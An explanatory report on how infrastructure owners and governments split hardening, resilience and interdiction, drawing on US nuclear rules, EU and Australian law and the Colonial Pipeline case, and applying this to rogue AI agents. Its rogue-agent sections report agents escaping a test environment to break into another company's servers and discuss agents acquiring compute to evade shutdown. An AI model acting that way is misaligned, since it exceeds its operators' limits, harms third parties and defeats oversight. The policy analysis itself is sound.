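# How infrastructure owners and states divide the work of defence, and whether the division can hold against rogue AI agents

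## Who protects infrastructure and who pursues attackers

Power grids, water supplies, pipelines, hospitals and payment networks are examples of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would badly damage a country's security, economy or public health. In most democracies, the companies and public utilities that run these systems also protect them from day to day. The state gathers intelligence on attackers, prosecutes them and, as a last resort, uses force against them. Cyberattacks strain this arrangement because an attacker abroad can reach a pumping station's controls without entering the country or the site.

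T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*, a trade-press article on utility security, reports that attackers broke into and encrypted the business computer systems of Stadtwerke Landsberg, a German municipal utility, and that German officials investigated. When this happens to a water utility, its own staff have to find out which machines the intruders have reached, separate the pumps and treatment plant from the office network, run equipment by hand if necessary and rebuild the damaged machines from backups. Outsiders can advise, but they do not know the plant. The staff have no power to seize a server in another country, freeze a ransom payment or arrest anybody. Police and prosecutors do that, with help from intelligence services that try to trace who is behind the attack. The armed forces may also be involved if a foreign government ordered the attack.

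In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps infrastructure owners with cyber defence, issued guidance on the utility's share of this work. The guidance, called CI Fortify, asked operators to plan for isolation and recovery (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Isolation means disconnecting operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) from suppliers, telecommunications networks and business systems. To do that and still deliver water, a utility must already know which customers matter most and which equipment serves them. Recovery means restoring compromised systems while still cut off, using backups and procedures that staff have tested. CISA warned that hackers working for foreign states had already positioned themselves inside infrastructure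 systems. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that such infiltration was the most acute threat, and blamed persistent under-investment in defence and resilience.

The National Cyber Strategy that the White House released on 6 March 2026 sets out the state's share of the work, with separate parts for protection and pursuit. Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* (2026) lists six parts in all. "Secure Critical Infrastructure" covers hardening the grid, water utilities and hospitals, while "Shape Adversary Behavior" covers the government's own cyber operations, including offensive ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, presented the strategy that month as an attempt to change how adversaries calculate the risk of attacking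 American infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026).

### Hardening, resilience and interdiction

An owner is the company or public utility that owns or operates an infrastructure system and is responsible for its daily security. Hardening is any change an owner makes in advance so that the system is more difficult to break into or misuse, such as closing a forgotten remote-access connection or fitting a dosing pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine. Resilience is the ability to keep essential service going during a failure or attack and to restore it afterwards. American policy has used the word more broadly. The definition in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) of 2013 also includes preparing for and adapting to changing conditions, which overlaps with hardening. The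 national plan, *NIPP 2013* (2013), reproduces that definition.

Interdiction means finding an attacker outside the defended system and stopping it there, by disabling its machines, accounts or resources, making arrests or using force. It differs from hardening, which takes place within the defended system, as when a utility blocks hostile traffic at its own firewall. Police who seize the server that sent the traffic are interdicting. One form of interdiction is the takedown, an operation that disables the servers, domains or infected machines an attacker depends on. In hacking back, by contrast, an attack victim, or a firm it hires, enters the attacker's systems without government authority. Some governments also have a step-in power, which lets the state direct an owner's response to an attack or act on the owner's systems itself.

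Expelling an intruder who is already inside fits neither term well. It happens on the owner's own machines, so it is not interdiction, but CISA wants a role in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reported that the agency promised in an October 2026 strategy to replace "passive defense" with something more aggressive, and that its acting director wrote of evicting intruders "decisively".

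An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a browser or a command line. (US executive agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since an order of 29 September 2026. The term does not denote a higher level of capability.) Non-agentic defence uses no such agents. It relies on fixed rules, physical design, human work and AI tools that answer a bounded request. For example, an engineer might ask a language model to look for mistakes in a firewall's settings and then correct them herself, or a utility might use a relay that trips automatically at a set voltage. A program that hunts for intruders on its own initiative, decides which machines to disconnect and disconnects them falls outside non-agentic defence.

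### From PDD-63 to the National Resilience Strategy

The division of work depends partly on who owns the infrastructure. Private companies built and ran much of the American telephone, power and pipeline networks, and in the 1980s and 1990s Britain and many other countries sold utilities that the state had run for decades. When a private company runs a power station, the government has to persuade, pay or regulate that company to get the station defended.

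The United States made persuasion its official approach in 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which called for partnerships between agencies and companies. CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a think-tank study that drew on 38 interviews, found that partnerships with a definite project and an end date generally did better than permanent forums, whose goals were often vague. The exceptions were finance and information technology, where standing partnerships lasted.

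The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote the partnership approach into a National Infrastructure Protection Plan in 2006 and revised the plan in 2009 and 2013. The 2013 revision followed PPD-21, in which President Obama called owners "uniquely positioned to manage risks to their individual operations and assets". In *NIPP 2013*, DHS described the partnership as a collaboration rather than a chain of command. It admitted that government and industry had "aligned, but not identical, interests", and hoped that timely threat information would encourage companies to do more than their commercial interest required.

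President Biden replaced PPD-21 on 30 April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). The memorandum revised the roles of federal agencies and made the director of CISA the national coordinator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). It kept 16 sectors, each with a sector agency, the government department responsible for dealing with that sector's owners. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, told its members that the memorandum gave more weight to minimum security requirements, in line with a national cyber strategy that recognised the limits of a voluntary approach. CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* said the work would end with a 2025 national plan to replace the one from 2013.

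President Trump then changed direction with Executive Order 14239, signed on 18 March 2025, which moved responsibility for preparedness towards states and localities, with the federal government in a supporting role. The order also started a review of infrastructure policy and called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. MeriTalk's *Trump ‘National Resilience Strategy’ Pushing Risk Management to States* noted that the order gave no details of what the change would cost the states.

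DHS told GAO, the auditing office of Congress, that it had paused NSM-22 during the review and did not expect final guidance until June 2026. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out that month, about a year late. It does not mention NSM-22, so it neither revived the memorandum nor cancelled it. The older structure was still in place in March 2026, when presidential directives gave DHS, acting through CISA, the lead in voluntary partnerships across the 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (Humphreys, 2026). Humphreys thought Congress faced a choice between restoring the national framework and passing its core functions to the states. He expected that the administration's policies, if fully enacted, would probably replace the national system with a diverse set of local ones.

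*DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported that in 2025 the administration eliminated the partnership framework through which infrastructure owners and agencies met, despite protests from experts and operators. In July 2026 DHS introduced a successor called ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) described it as an advisory body with four types of council and an initial term of two years.

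In its resilience strategy, the White House asked industry to build in resilience as standard and told states to stop relying on federal money for predictable disruptions. The federal government kept responsibility for defending the homeland and for events that no state can manage alone or no company can coordinate. Since 2025, therefore, responsibility for hardening and resilience has been shifting further from the federal government to states and industry, while interdiction has remained federal.

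### How much infrastructure is in private hands

For two decades officials, journalists and business groups have repeated that the private sector owns about 85 percent of American critical infrastructure, a figure often used to justify leaving so much of the defence to owners. FBI director Christopher Wray and Senator Angus King both cited it in the days around the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline.

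In *Is It Really 85 Percent?* (2021), Paul Rosenzweig, a former DHS official, tried to trace the source of the 85 percent figure. He found a 2011 report by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, that cited a 2009 GAO report, which attributed the figure to DHS. GAO had also printed it in 2006 without a source. The earliest appearance that he and his readers could find was in the 2002 National Strategy for Homeland Security, which also gave no source. Two earlier government reports where such a statistic would naturally have appeared, from 1997 and January 2001, do not contain it. Rosenzweig concluded that the figure was a good-faith estimate with no survey or census behind it. Christopher Bellavita had made much the same case in 2009. A colleague also told Rosenzweig that DHS had deliberately left the number out of its Quadrennial Homeland Security Review because it had no factual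 grounding.

Three students at George Washington University later tried to measure private ownership in three sectors: water and wastewater, non-nuclear energy, and food and agriculture. Their adviser, Rosenzweig (2022), reported in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* that the answer varied by sector and depended heavily on what was counted, such as organisations or customers. In Florida, for example, private companies own 77 percent of utilities, but the 23 percent in public hands serve 92 percent of the population.

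Three sectors out of 16 are too few to give a national total, so nobody has a sound replacement for the 85 percent figure. GAO has more recently written that the private sector "mostly" owns critical infrastructure, which is about as much as the evidence allows. People still cite the old figure. MeriTalk reported that Tom Fanning, the retired head of the electricity company Southern Company, told a conference the share was "roughly 85% or more". The Hoover Institution (2026) printed 85 percent as fact in an infographic.

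The exact share of infrastructure that is privately owned matters less to the division of defence than people who cite it suppose. A town that owns its waterworks has the same daily security work as a private company and no more power to pursue a hacker abroad. Public ownership also does not guarantee better protection. Dale Peterson, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, writes that the water sector has some excellent performers but that people in the field generally consider it far behind the large private electricity, oil and gas companies. He argues that, on the data to date, public ownership and control have brought weaker security and higher risk than private ownership. If he is right, public owners do their share of the work less well, but that share is still to protect their own systems, not to pursue attackers.

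### What makes an AI agent "rogue"

A rogue AI agent is one that takes significant actions outside the limits its operator set, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. It need not be malicious. A criminal's agent that breaks into a hospital on command is not rogue, since it does what its operator wants. The term became common in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company.

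Some experts think the word "rogue" understates the developers' responsibility. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. He said they communicated with each other because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

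The disagreement is about what counts as an instruction. If the incentives that training creates are instructions, almost everything an agent does is instructed and almost no agent counts as rogue. If an instruction is something a person asked for, the agents acted without one, because nobody at OpenAI told them to break into another company. The narrower meaning is more useful to a defender. Police can arrest or deter a person who decides to attack, but when no person made that decision, they have to find the machines running the agent and someone able to switch it off. Misra and Guerrero-Saade may well be right about the cause, and the narrower definition doesn't assign blame, since a developer can be negligent even when its agent is rogue.

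Switching the agent off may not be simple. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent could rent or steal computing power elsewhere, so that its developer could no longer switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought this unrealistic for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places could host them. If he is right, whoever has to find a runaway agent of that size would have few places to search.

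Many owners would struggle to defend against such an agent on their own. Gulf News noted that a company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch software and build protection. These owners could buy autonomous AI defenders, but each defender would be another agent that might exceed its limits, this one inside the owner's systems. Or they could keep to non-agentic defence and leave the pursuit of attackers to the state.

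Even now, the state does not interdict entirely by itself. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum for a programme in which vetted companies may run cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (2026) reported that officials will have to approve each operation in writing and may not approve any that is likely to kill or seriously injure people. The companies act under government direction, so the state still decides when to interdict. This leaves open whether many owners can harden their systems without autonomous AI while the state alone decides when to interdict rogue AI agents.

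## Where an owner's duty ends and the state's begins

American regulators have set out the limit of an owner's duty most fully for nuclear power. A company that runs a reactor must have guards who can defeat a specified kind of attack, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design basis threat. Against a stronger force, the company depends on the police and the armed forces. Under a second rule, the company does not have to design the plant to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. Owners in most other industries have only a general duty to take reasonable precautions. If the state takes over from them, it does so under emergency powers that vary widely between countries.

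### The design basis threat

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* contains the public version of the design basis threat. It describes attackers who have military training, are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, arrive by land or water, and may split into groups that attack from several sides. An employee may be helping them, and a truck or boat bomb may accompany the assault. The last threat listed is "a cyber attack", but the section does not describe that attacker's skill or tools.

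The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current version, staff worked out the size of the force by studying hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC disagreed, citing a government report that described four coordinated hijackings rather than one attack by 19 people.

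The NRC includes an attack in an owner's duty if "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against it. The limit comes largely from the law on weapons. Private guards generally have only the weapons that civilians may own. Congress allowed the NRC in 2005 to authorise better ones, but the most powerful remain with the police and the armed forces. The courts have held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, although it may when asking for more than that.

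Attack from the air falls outside the design basis threat. About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule asked the NRC to consider barriers of steel beams and cables to stop aircraft before they hit a reactor. The NRC refused. It considered active defence against aircraft a job for the military, because it might require missiles and someone would have to confirm within minutes that an airliner was hostile and get permission to fire. But orders that the NRC issued after the 2001 attacks required owners to plan how to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant. An owner's duty to limit the damage therefore extends to attacks that only the government is expected to stop.

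Several commenters asked for a clear boundary between the owner's and the government's responsibilities. The NRC replied that a set boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It expected guards facing a force stronger than the design basis threat to keep fighting, though with declining effectiveness, while police and federal agencies came to help. It also opposed replacing private guards with federal ones, because a plant under attack would then have two chains of command, both responsible for reactor safety.

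### Enemies of the United States

The other rule, the NRC's 10 CFR 50.13 (*Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*), dates from 1967. Under it, a company applying for a reactor licence need not provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against such attacks, whether the enemy is a foreign government or another person.

The rule grew out of a dispute over Turkey Point, a site about 25 miles south of Miami where Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He was less worried about an attack in 1967 than about one during the four decades the reactors would run. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, would not let him raise the matter at the licence hearing, and it adopted a general rule excluding such objections while the case was still going on.

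In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld both decisions. The Commission had argued that a civilian company could not predict what weapons an enemy would use or design a plant to resist them all. It added that countries traditionally leave defence against enemy attack to their armed forces, so that all citizens share the burden, and that much of the relevant information was secret. The court accepted that requiring plants to withstand such attacks could have stifled civilian nuclear power. In its view, Congress wanted an applicant to show that the plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", and did not expect it to be invulnerable to a foreign enemy.

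Taken literally, the 1967 rule might excuse an owner from defending against any terrorist group hostile to the United States. The nuclear industry made this argument in 1994, when the NRC added truck bombs to the design basis threat after the bombing of the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant. The NRC answered that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than defending against a missile. In 2007 it defined the threat by what attackers can do, regardless of their identity, sponsor or nationality, so a plant's guards must be able to defeat a small team with rifles even if a foreign government sent it.

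The consumer group Public Citizen and the State of New York were among those who challenged the 2007 rule for leaving out attack from the air. They lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The majority compared an airliner to a missile, since guards have no anti-aircraft weapons to use before the impact and cannot fight the crew after it. The NRC could therefore rely on other agencies to prevent such an attack. But the majority also noted that the 1968 case's wide discretion to ignore enemy attack and sabotage would no longer apply, because the NRC had since made the design basis threat part of adequate protection and Congress had ordered it to revise the threat.

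Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the NRC could divide the work according to what private guards can reasonably do, but he dissented on aircraft. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies to show that a crash was unlikely to damage the core and release dangerous radiation, but every study in the public record suggested that some plants might not withstand an airliner. According to one, even a light aircraft hitting the control building could cause a meltdown. The majority did not settle which studies were right because it only had to decide whether the NRC's judgement was arbitrary. Its decision shows that the division of work is legal but does not show that it keeps the public safe. If the military fails to stop the aircraft, safety depends on how well the plant survives the crash.

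### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC stages mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises, at each plant every three years to test whether owners can do their share. Inspectors first spend a week touring the site and studying its defences, and write attack scenarios with advice from US Special Operations Command. A few weeks later, mock attackers with laser equipment and blank-firing weapons try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or expose spent fuel. The NRC judges an exercise ineffective if the attackers "destroy" the whole set. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

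The guards usually win these exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, two of them at a fuel facility. Thirty were effective, two were ineffective, and in one the mock attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. In 2023, the NRC rated 33 of 35 exercises effective and one ineffective, and could not judge the other. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

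The exercises are good evidence that guards can defeat the attack described in the rule, but weaker evidence that they can defeat a surprise attack. Owners know weeks ahead when the attack will come and can object to parts of the scenario they consider unrealistic. The industry also supplies the mock attackers. NRC staff describe two teams, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and the other by the power companies Entergy and NextEra. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

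The mock attacks involve guards and guns, and inspectors check computer security separately. In 2025 they recorded 61 security findings at power plants, 41 of them about cybersecurity. They carried out 26 cybersecurity inspections that year, and 18 inspections built around mock attacks, which produced five findings. The NRC rated 59 of the 61 findings as having very low significance. It expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as companies gain experience, since that inspection programme began only in 2022. Still, most of the recorded security findings in the country's most closely guarded civilian industry concern cybersecurity, where the public rule gives the least detail.

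The government is now reducing its role in the tests. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported in April that the commissioners had agreed to phase out exercises led by the NRC. After the cycle that ends in 2028, the agency plans to observe a single exercise run by the owner. Until then, staff intend to limit the complexity of scenarios, according to the NRC paper that proposed the changes. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reported that the changes would cut inspection time from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

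The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC in July 2025 to end the exercises it leads, and President Trump had ordered the agency to remove unnecessary burdens. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* criticised the agency for returning to pre-9/11 standards. NRC staff had acknowledged that mock attacks were still exposing weaknesses that inspectors could not readily find in written security plans. Owners may well keep finding those weaknesses when they run the exercises themselves, but the government will have less independent evidence that they do. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would also change the security requirements themselves.

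### Duties in other industries

Outside nuclear power, American policy has left the limit much vaguer. The White House's 2003 strategy for the physical protection of infrastructure said that companies invest in security according to what they know about the risks and what is "economically justifiable". A company looks to the government for help when a threat exceeds what it can handle with reasonable extra spending.

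The NRC therefore may not use cost to reduce adequate protection, whereas under the general doctrine cost largely determines how much an owner does. A small water company may reach the limit of the spending it can justify long before it is safe from a competent criminal gang. It can then ask the government for help, but the doctrine gives it no right to that help and names no agency that must make up the difference. Binding rules narrow this gap in some sectors. Large parts of the electricity grid, for example, must meet cybersecurity standards.

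The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 makes cybersecurity a legal duty in 18 sectors, mainly for medium-sized and large organisations. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, considering the state of the art, the cost, their size and exposure to risk, and the harm an incident could do to society. Managers must approve the measures and can be held liable if their organisation breaks the rules. The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments must maintain response teams that help organisations deal with incidents.

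A companion directive on the resilience of critical entities, known as CER, covers dangers other than cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. Each government first had to assess the risks to essential services by January 2026 and identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026. A company identified as critical then has nine months from notification to assess its own risks and ten months before it must take protective measures. Governments must support these companies and may pay some of their costs if the public interest justifies it.

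Neither directive sets a European equivalent of the design basis threat. A German utility must protect itself in proportion to the risk, but no one has told it how large or skilled an attacker it must be able to defeat. Both directives leave national security and law enforcement to the member states. They are firmer than American doctrine about who must prepare and who supervises, but just as vague about when an attack becomes too much for the owner to handle. The rules also took effect late in many places, and in November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states that had not fully written NIS2 into national law on time.

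### When the state can step in

A general duty to prepare does not settle who is in charge during an attack. Someone has to decide when the owner can no longer cope, and the owner needs to know which orders to obey and who pays if obeying them causes damage. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) addresses these questions in unusual detail.

Since December 2021, the Australian minister for home affairs has been able to authorise officials to demand information from an owner during a serious cyber incident, or to order the owner to do or stop doing something. If that would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to act on the owner's computers itself. The minister must first be satisfied that the incident affects, or is likely to affect, a critical asset, that it poses a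 serious risk to the country's stability, defence or national security, and that no other law offers an effective remedy. An order also requires that the owner be unwilling or unable to resolve the incident. Direct intervention also needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister.

Disobeying an order to act is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Owners that comply in good faith are protected from claims for damages. The minister may not use these powers to authorise offensive cyber action against the attacker. The Directorate could remove an intruder's software from a power company's network, for instance, but would need other authority to disable the intruder's own server. The Australian step-in power is therefore emergency protection carried out by the state on the owner's property, not interdiction.

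While the bill was before Parliament, Microsoft and other technology companies objected that officials unfamiliar with a network could make an incident worse. By the end of 2024 the government had not reported using its power to intervene directly, so there is no public case to test the objection against. Clare O'Neil, the minister responsible for the powers during the large data thefts from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022, complained the next year that they had been useless in practice. They were meant for stopping an attack, but by then she was dealing with stolen data. Parliament amended the Act in late 2024 so that the government could also give directions about the consequences of an incident and about hazards other than cyberattacks.

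The United States has a comparable power for the electricity grid. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, applies to a "grid security emergency", which can be an electronic attack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a physical attack that threatens essential parts of the grid. Once the president has identified the emergency in writing, the secretary of energy can order grid owners and operators to take emergency measures, without a hearing if necessary, for up to 15 days at a time. A utility that has to break a reliability standard to obey an order is not treated as violating it, and may be able to recover its costs through a mechanism set by the federal energy regulator.

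No president had declared a grid security emergency by the end of 2024. But the Energy Department has often used an older power, in section 202(c) of the same Act, to order power stations to run during shortages and other emergencies, including storms and heatwaves. In 2025 it used the section to keep ageing coal plants open. American officials are therefore used to directing electricity companies in an emergency, but have no experience of doing so under section 215A during a cyberattack.

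### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In the best-known American case, the owner never formally handed responsibility to the state. Early on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals using software from a group called DarkSide had entered through an old remote-access account that had no second login check, and had encrypted business systems. The company did not know whether they could reach the computers that controlled the pipeline, so it shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe in little more than an hour. The pipeline carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast.

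Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, later told Congress that he had made the decision to pay the ransom. The company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. A White House official said at the time that whether to pay was a matter for the private sector. The government dealt with the effects of the shutdown by relaxing limits on truck drivers' hours and rules on fuel and shipping, so that petrol could reach the affected states by other routes. Drivers still emptied many filling stations in the Southeast. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on 12 May.

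The pursuit was the government's job, and it partly succeeded. The FBI traced the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address whose private key it had obtained, and a judge approved the seizure. On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 bitcoin, about 85 percent of what Colonial had paid. Bitcoin's price had fallen so much since the payment that these coins were worth only about $2.3 million. The pipeline had already been running again for weeks, so the recovery played no part in restoring the fuel supply.

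The owner restored service and the state pursued the criminals, as is usual. But the company also decided on its own to shut down the pipeline, within an hour and with little information, and that decision had national consequences. Probably nobody in government could have made a better one that morning, because nobody there knew Colonial's network. The state's influence came before and after the attack. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines, but within three weeks of the attack it issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because it believed Colonial had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand. The regulator thus left the decision to shut down with the owner, but held the owner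 responsible for being ready to carry it out.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

Colonial soon knew it was dealing with criminals because they left a ransom note. A rogue AI agent might not leave one. Suppose a water utility finds an intruder in its network, trying passwords and copying files. The intruder could be a foreign intelligence service, a gang, an AI agent sent by either, or an agent that has escaped from a developer's test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. The traces on the utility's machines might look much the same in each case.

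The utility can do most of its own work without knowing who the intruder is, since isolation and recovery are much the same in either case. NIS2 bases an organisation's duties on the risk and the effects of an incident, and the NRC considers attackers' capabilities, not their identity. The 1967 nuclear rule would be more awkward to apply, because it concerns attacks by a government or another person and a rogue agent is neither. Even so, an owner could hardly use the rule to avoid defending its computers, since the design basis threat already includes a cyber attack.

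The nuclear model is less useful for deciding how strong an intruder the utility should have to repel. A physical attack can exceed what guards can stop because the law denies them the weapons they would need. No equivalent law reserves certain defensive software for the state. An owner may generally install whatever protection it likes on its own machines, and the law stops it only from entering someone else's, since hacking back is a crime in most countries. Computer defence is therefore divided mainly by place, with the owner responsible inside its network and the state outside it. The owner must still deal with skilled intruders once they are inside, even if no utility of its size could reasonably be expected to keep them out.

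Some step-in powers also depend on the intent behind an attack. The cyber part of section 215A requires a "malicious act", and government lawyers might disagree about whether an agent has committed one if nobody intended any harm. The president could perhaps treat the developer's recklessness as malice, or the energy secretary could use section 202(c), which has no such requirement. The SOCI Act looks less open to this dispute, because it defines a cyber incident by unauthorised access or interference, not by motive. No court has had to apply either law to a rogue agent.

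The state needs to know who the attacker is much sooner than the owner does. In major cyber incidents, a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, made DHS the lead federal agency for helping the victim protect and restore its systems, and the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, the lead for investigating and disrupting the attacker. DHS can start helping the victim before anyone knows who the attacker is, but the right way to disrupt the attacker depends on its identity. Police need evidence for a warrant against a gang, and a government acting against another state's hackers has to consider how that state will respond. If the intruder is an AI agent from a developer's test, the quickest remedy may be to call the developer. Officials who mistake a test for a foreign operation could lose hours in which the developer might have shut the agent down, or start a confrontation with an uninvolved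 country.

### The responsibilities of AI companies

The emergency powers described above were written for a government and the owner under attack. They give no particular role to the developer of an intruding agent, although the developer may know more than anyone else about how to stop it. They also give no particular role to the cloud company whose machines the agent is using.

In November 2024, DHS began to divide these responsibilities with a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It sets out separate roles for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and the public sector. Under the framework, cloud providers should secure their data centres, watch for unusual activity and give people a way to report it. Developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and build them securely. Owners should maintain strong cybersecurity,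 monitor how AI performs in their systems and tell developers what they find.

Much of this concerns AI that an owner has chosen to use. A power company that buys a forecasting system has a contract with the supplier, a person to call and a reason to share its results. It has none of these with the developer of an agent that breaks in from outside. DHS considered both attacks that use AI and failures in the design of AI systems, but a rogue agent combines a failure at one company with an attack on another. The framework did not create a duty for the first company to help the second and, because it was voluntary, could not have enforced one.

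Proposals in 2026 to designate AI as critical infrastructure would bring AI companies more formally into the system. None of the 16 American sectors is devoted to AI, although the information technology sector already covers parts of the industry. A new sector would need a sector agency, and companies would probably gain regular contact with officials and better access to information about threats. Britain set a partial precedent in September 2024, when it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. It promised operators more government support in an emergency and left most new legal duties to later legislation.

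Designating AI companies as a critical infrastructure sector would suit cases where someone attacks one, for example to steal a model or to disable a data centre that hospitals depend on. It would fit less well when the company's own agent is the intruder. The American sector system treats its members as owners who need help protecting valuable systems, and designation alone would not add any duty for a developer to switch off an agent, preserve its records or pay a utility that the agent had damaged. Congress could attach such duties to a new sector, as it has attached binding standards to parts of the electricity grid.

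## Why owners protect too little and pursuit is left to the state

Outside nuclear power, the law lets most owners decide how much protection to pay for. An owner that weighs only its own costs and losses will often spend less than would be best for everyone, because part of the benefit goes to its neighbours and customers. The problem is more extreme for pursuit, because removing a criminal gang protects every company it might have attacked, including those that paid nothing towards the effort. Economists developed these arguments mainly for airlines, terrorism and car theft, but most of the reasoning also applies to utilities.

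### Two utilities on a shared network

In *Interdependent Security*, the economists Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked how much an organisation will spend on protection when its risk also depends on what others do. Their main example was an airline deciding whether to screen luggage. The airline can screen every bag its own passengers hand in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that screens none. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to the plane in London.

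Two utilities are in a similar position if their computers are connected, perhaps because they use the same maintenance contractor. Each can buy protection at a cost c, and would lose L in a breach. An unprotected utility has a probability p of being breached directly. If a utility's neighbour is unprotected, there is also a probability q that an intruder will break in there and spread to it. Protection stops every direct breach but not intruders who arrive from the neighbour. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that a second breach does no further damage, so a utility can lose L only once.

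If the neighbour has bought protection, the utility either pays c to do the same or expects to lose pL. It will invest if c is less than pL.

Now suppose the neighbour has not. With protection, the utility's expected cost is c + qL. Without it, the expected cost is pL + (1 − p)qL, where the factor (1 − p) appears because a spreading breach adds to the loss only if no direct breach has already happened. Investing is cheaper if

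c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q).

The most the utility will pay for protection has fallen from pL to pL(1 − q), because with an unprotected neighbour it might pay and still suffer the same loss.

Take L = 1000, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, which give limits of 200 and 180, and let protection cost 190. (Kunreuther and Heal used 185, with the same result.) One utility's expected cost is then:

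| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility invests** | 190 | 290 |
| **Utility does not invest** | 200 | 280 |

If both utilities invest, each pays 190, and one that stopped investing would see its expected cost rise to 200. If neither invests, each has an expected cost of 280, and one that invested alone would face 290. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither utility can do better by changing only its own choice. The utilities can stay at 280 even though both would prefer 190. To reach the better outcome, each needs to be confident that the other will invest.

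If protection costs more than 200, confidence that the other utility will invest is not enough. At 250, the utilities would be better off if both invested, since each would pay 250 instead of facing an expected cost of 280. But each would do better still if only the other invested, because its own expected cost would then be 200. So neither invests, and each faces the expected cost of 280. This prisoner's dilemma arises at every cost between 200 and 280. Regulation, a subsidy or something similar has to change the utilities' incentives.

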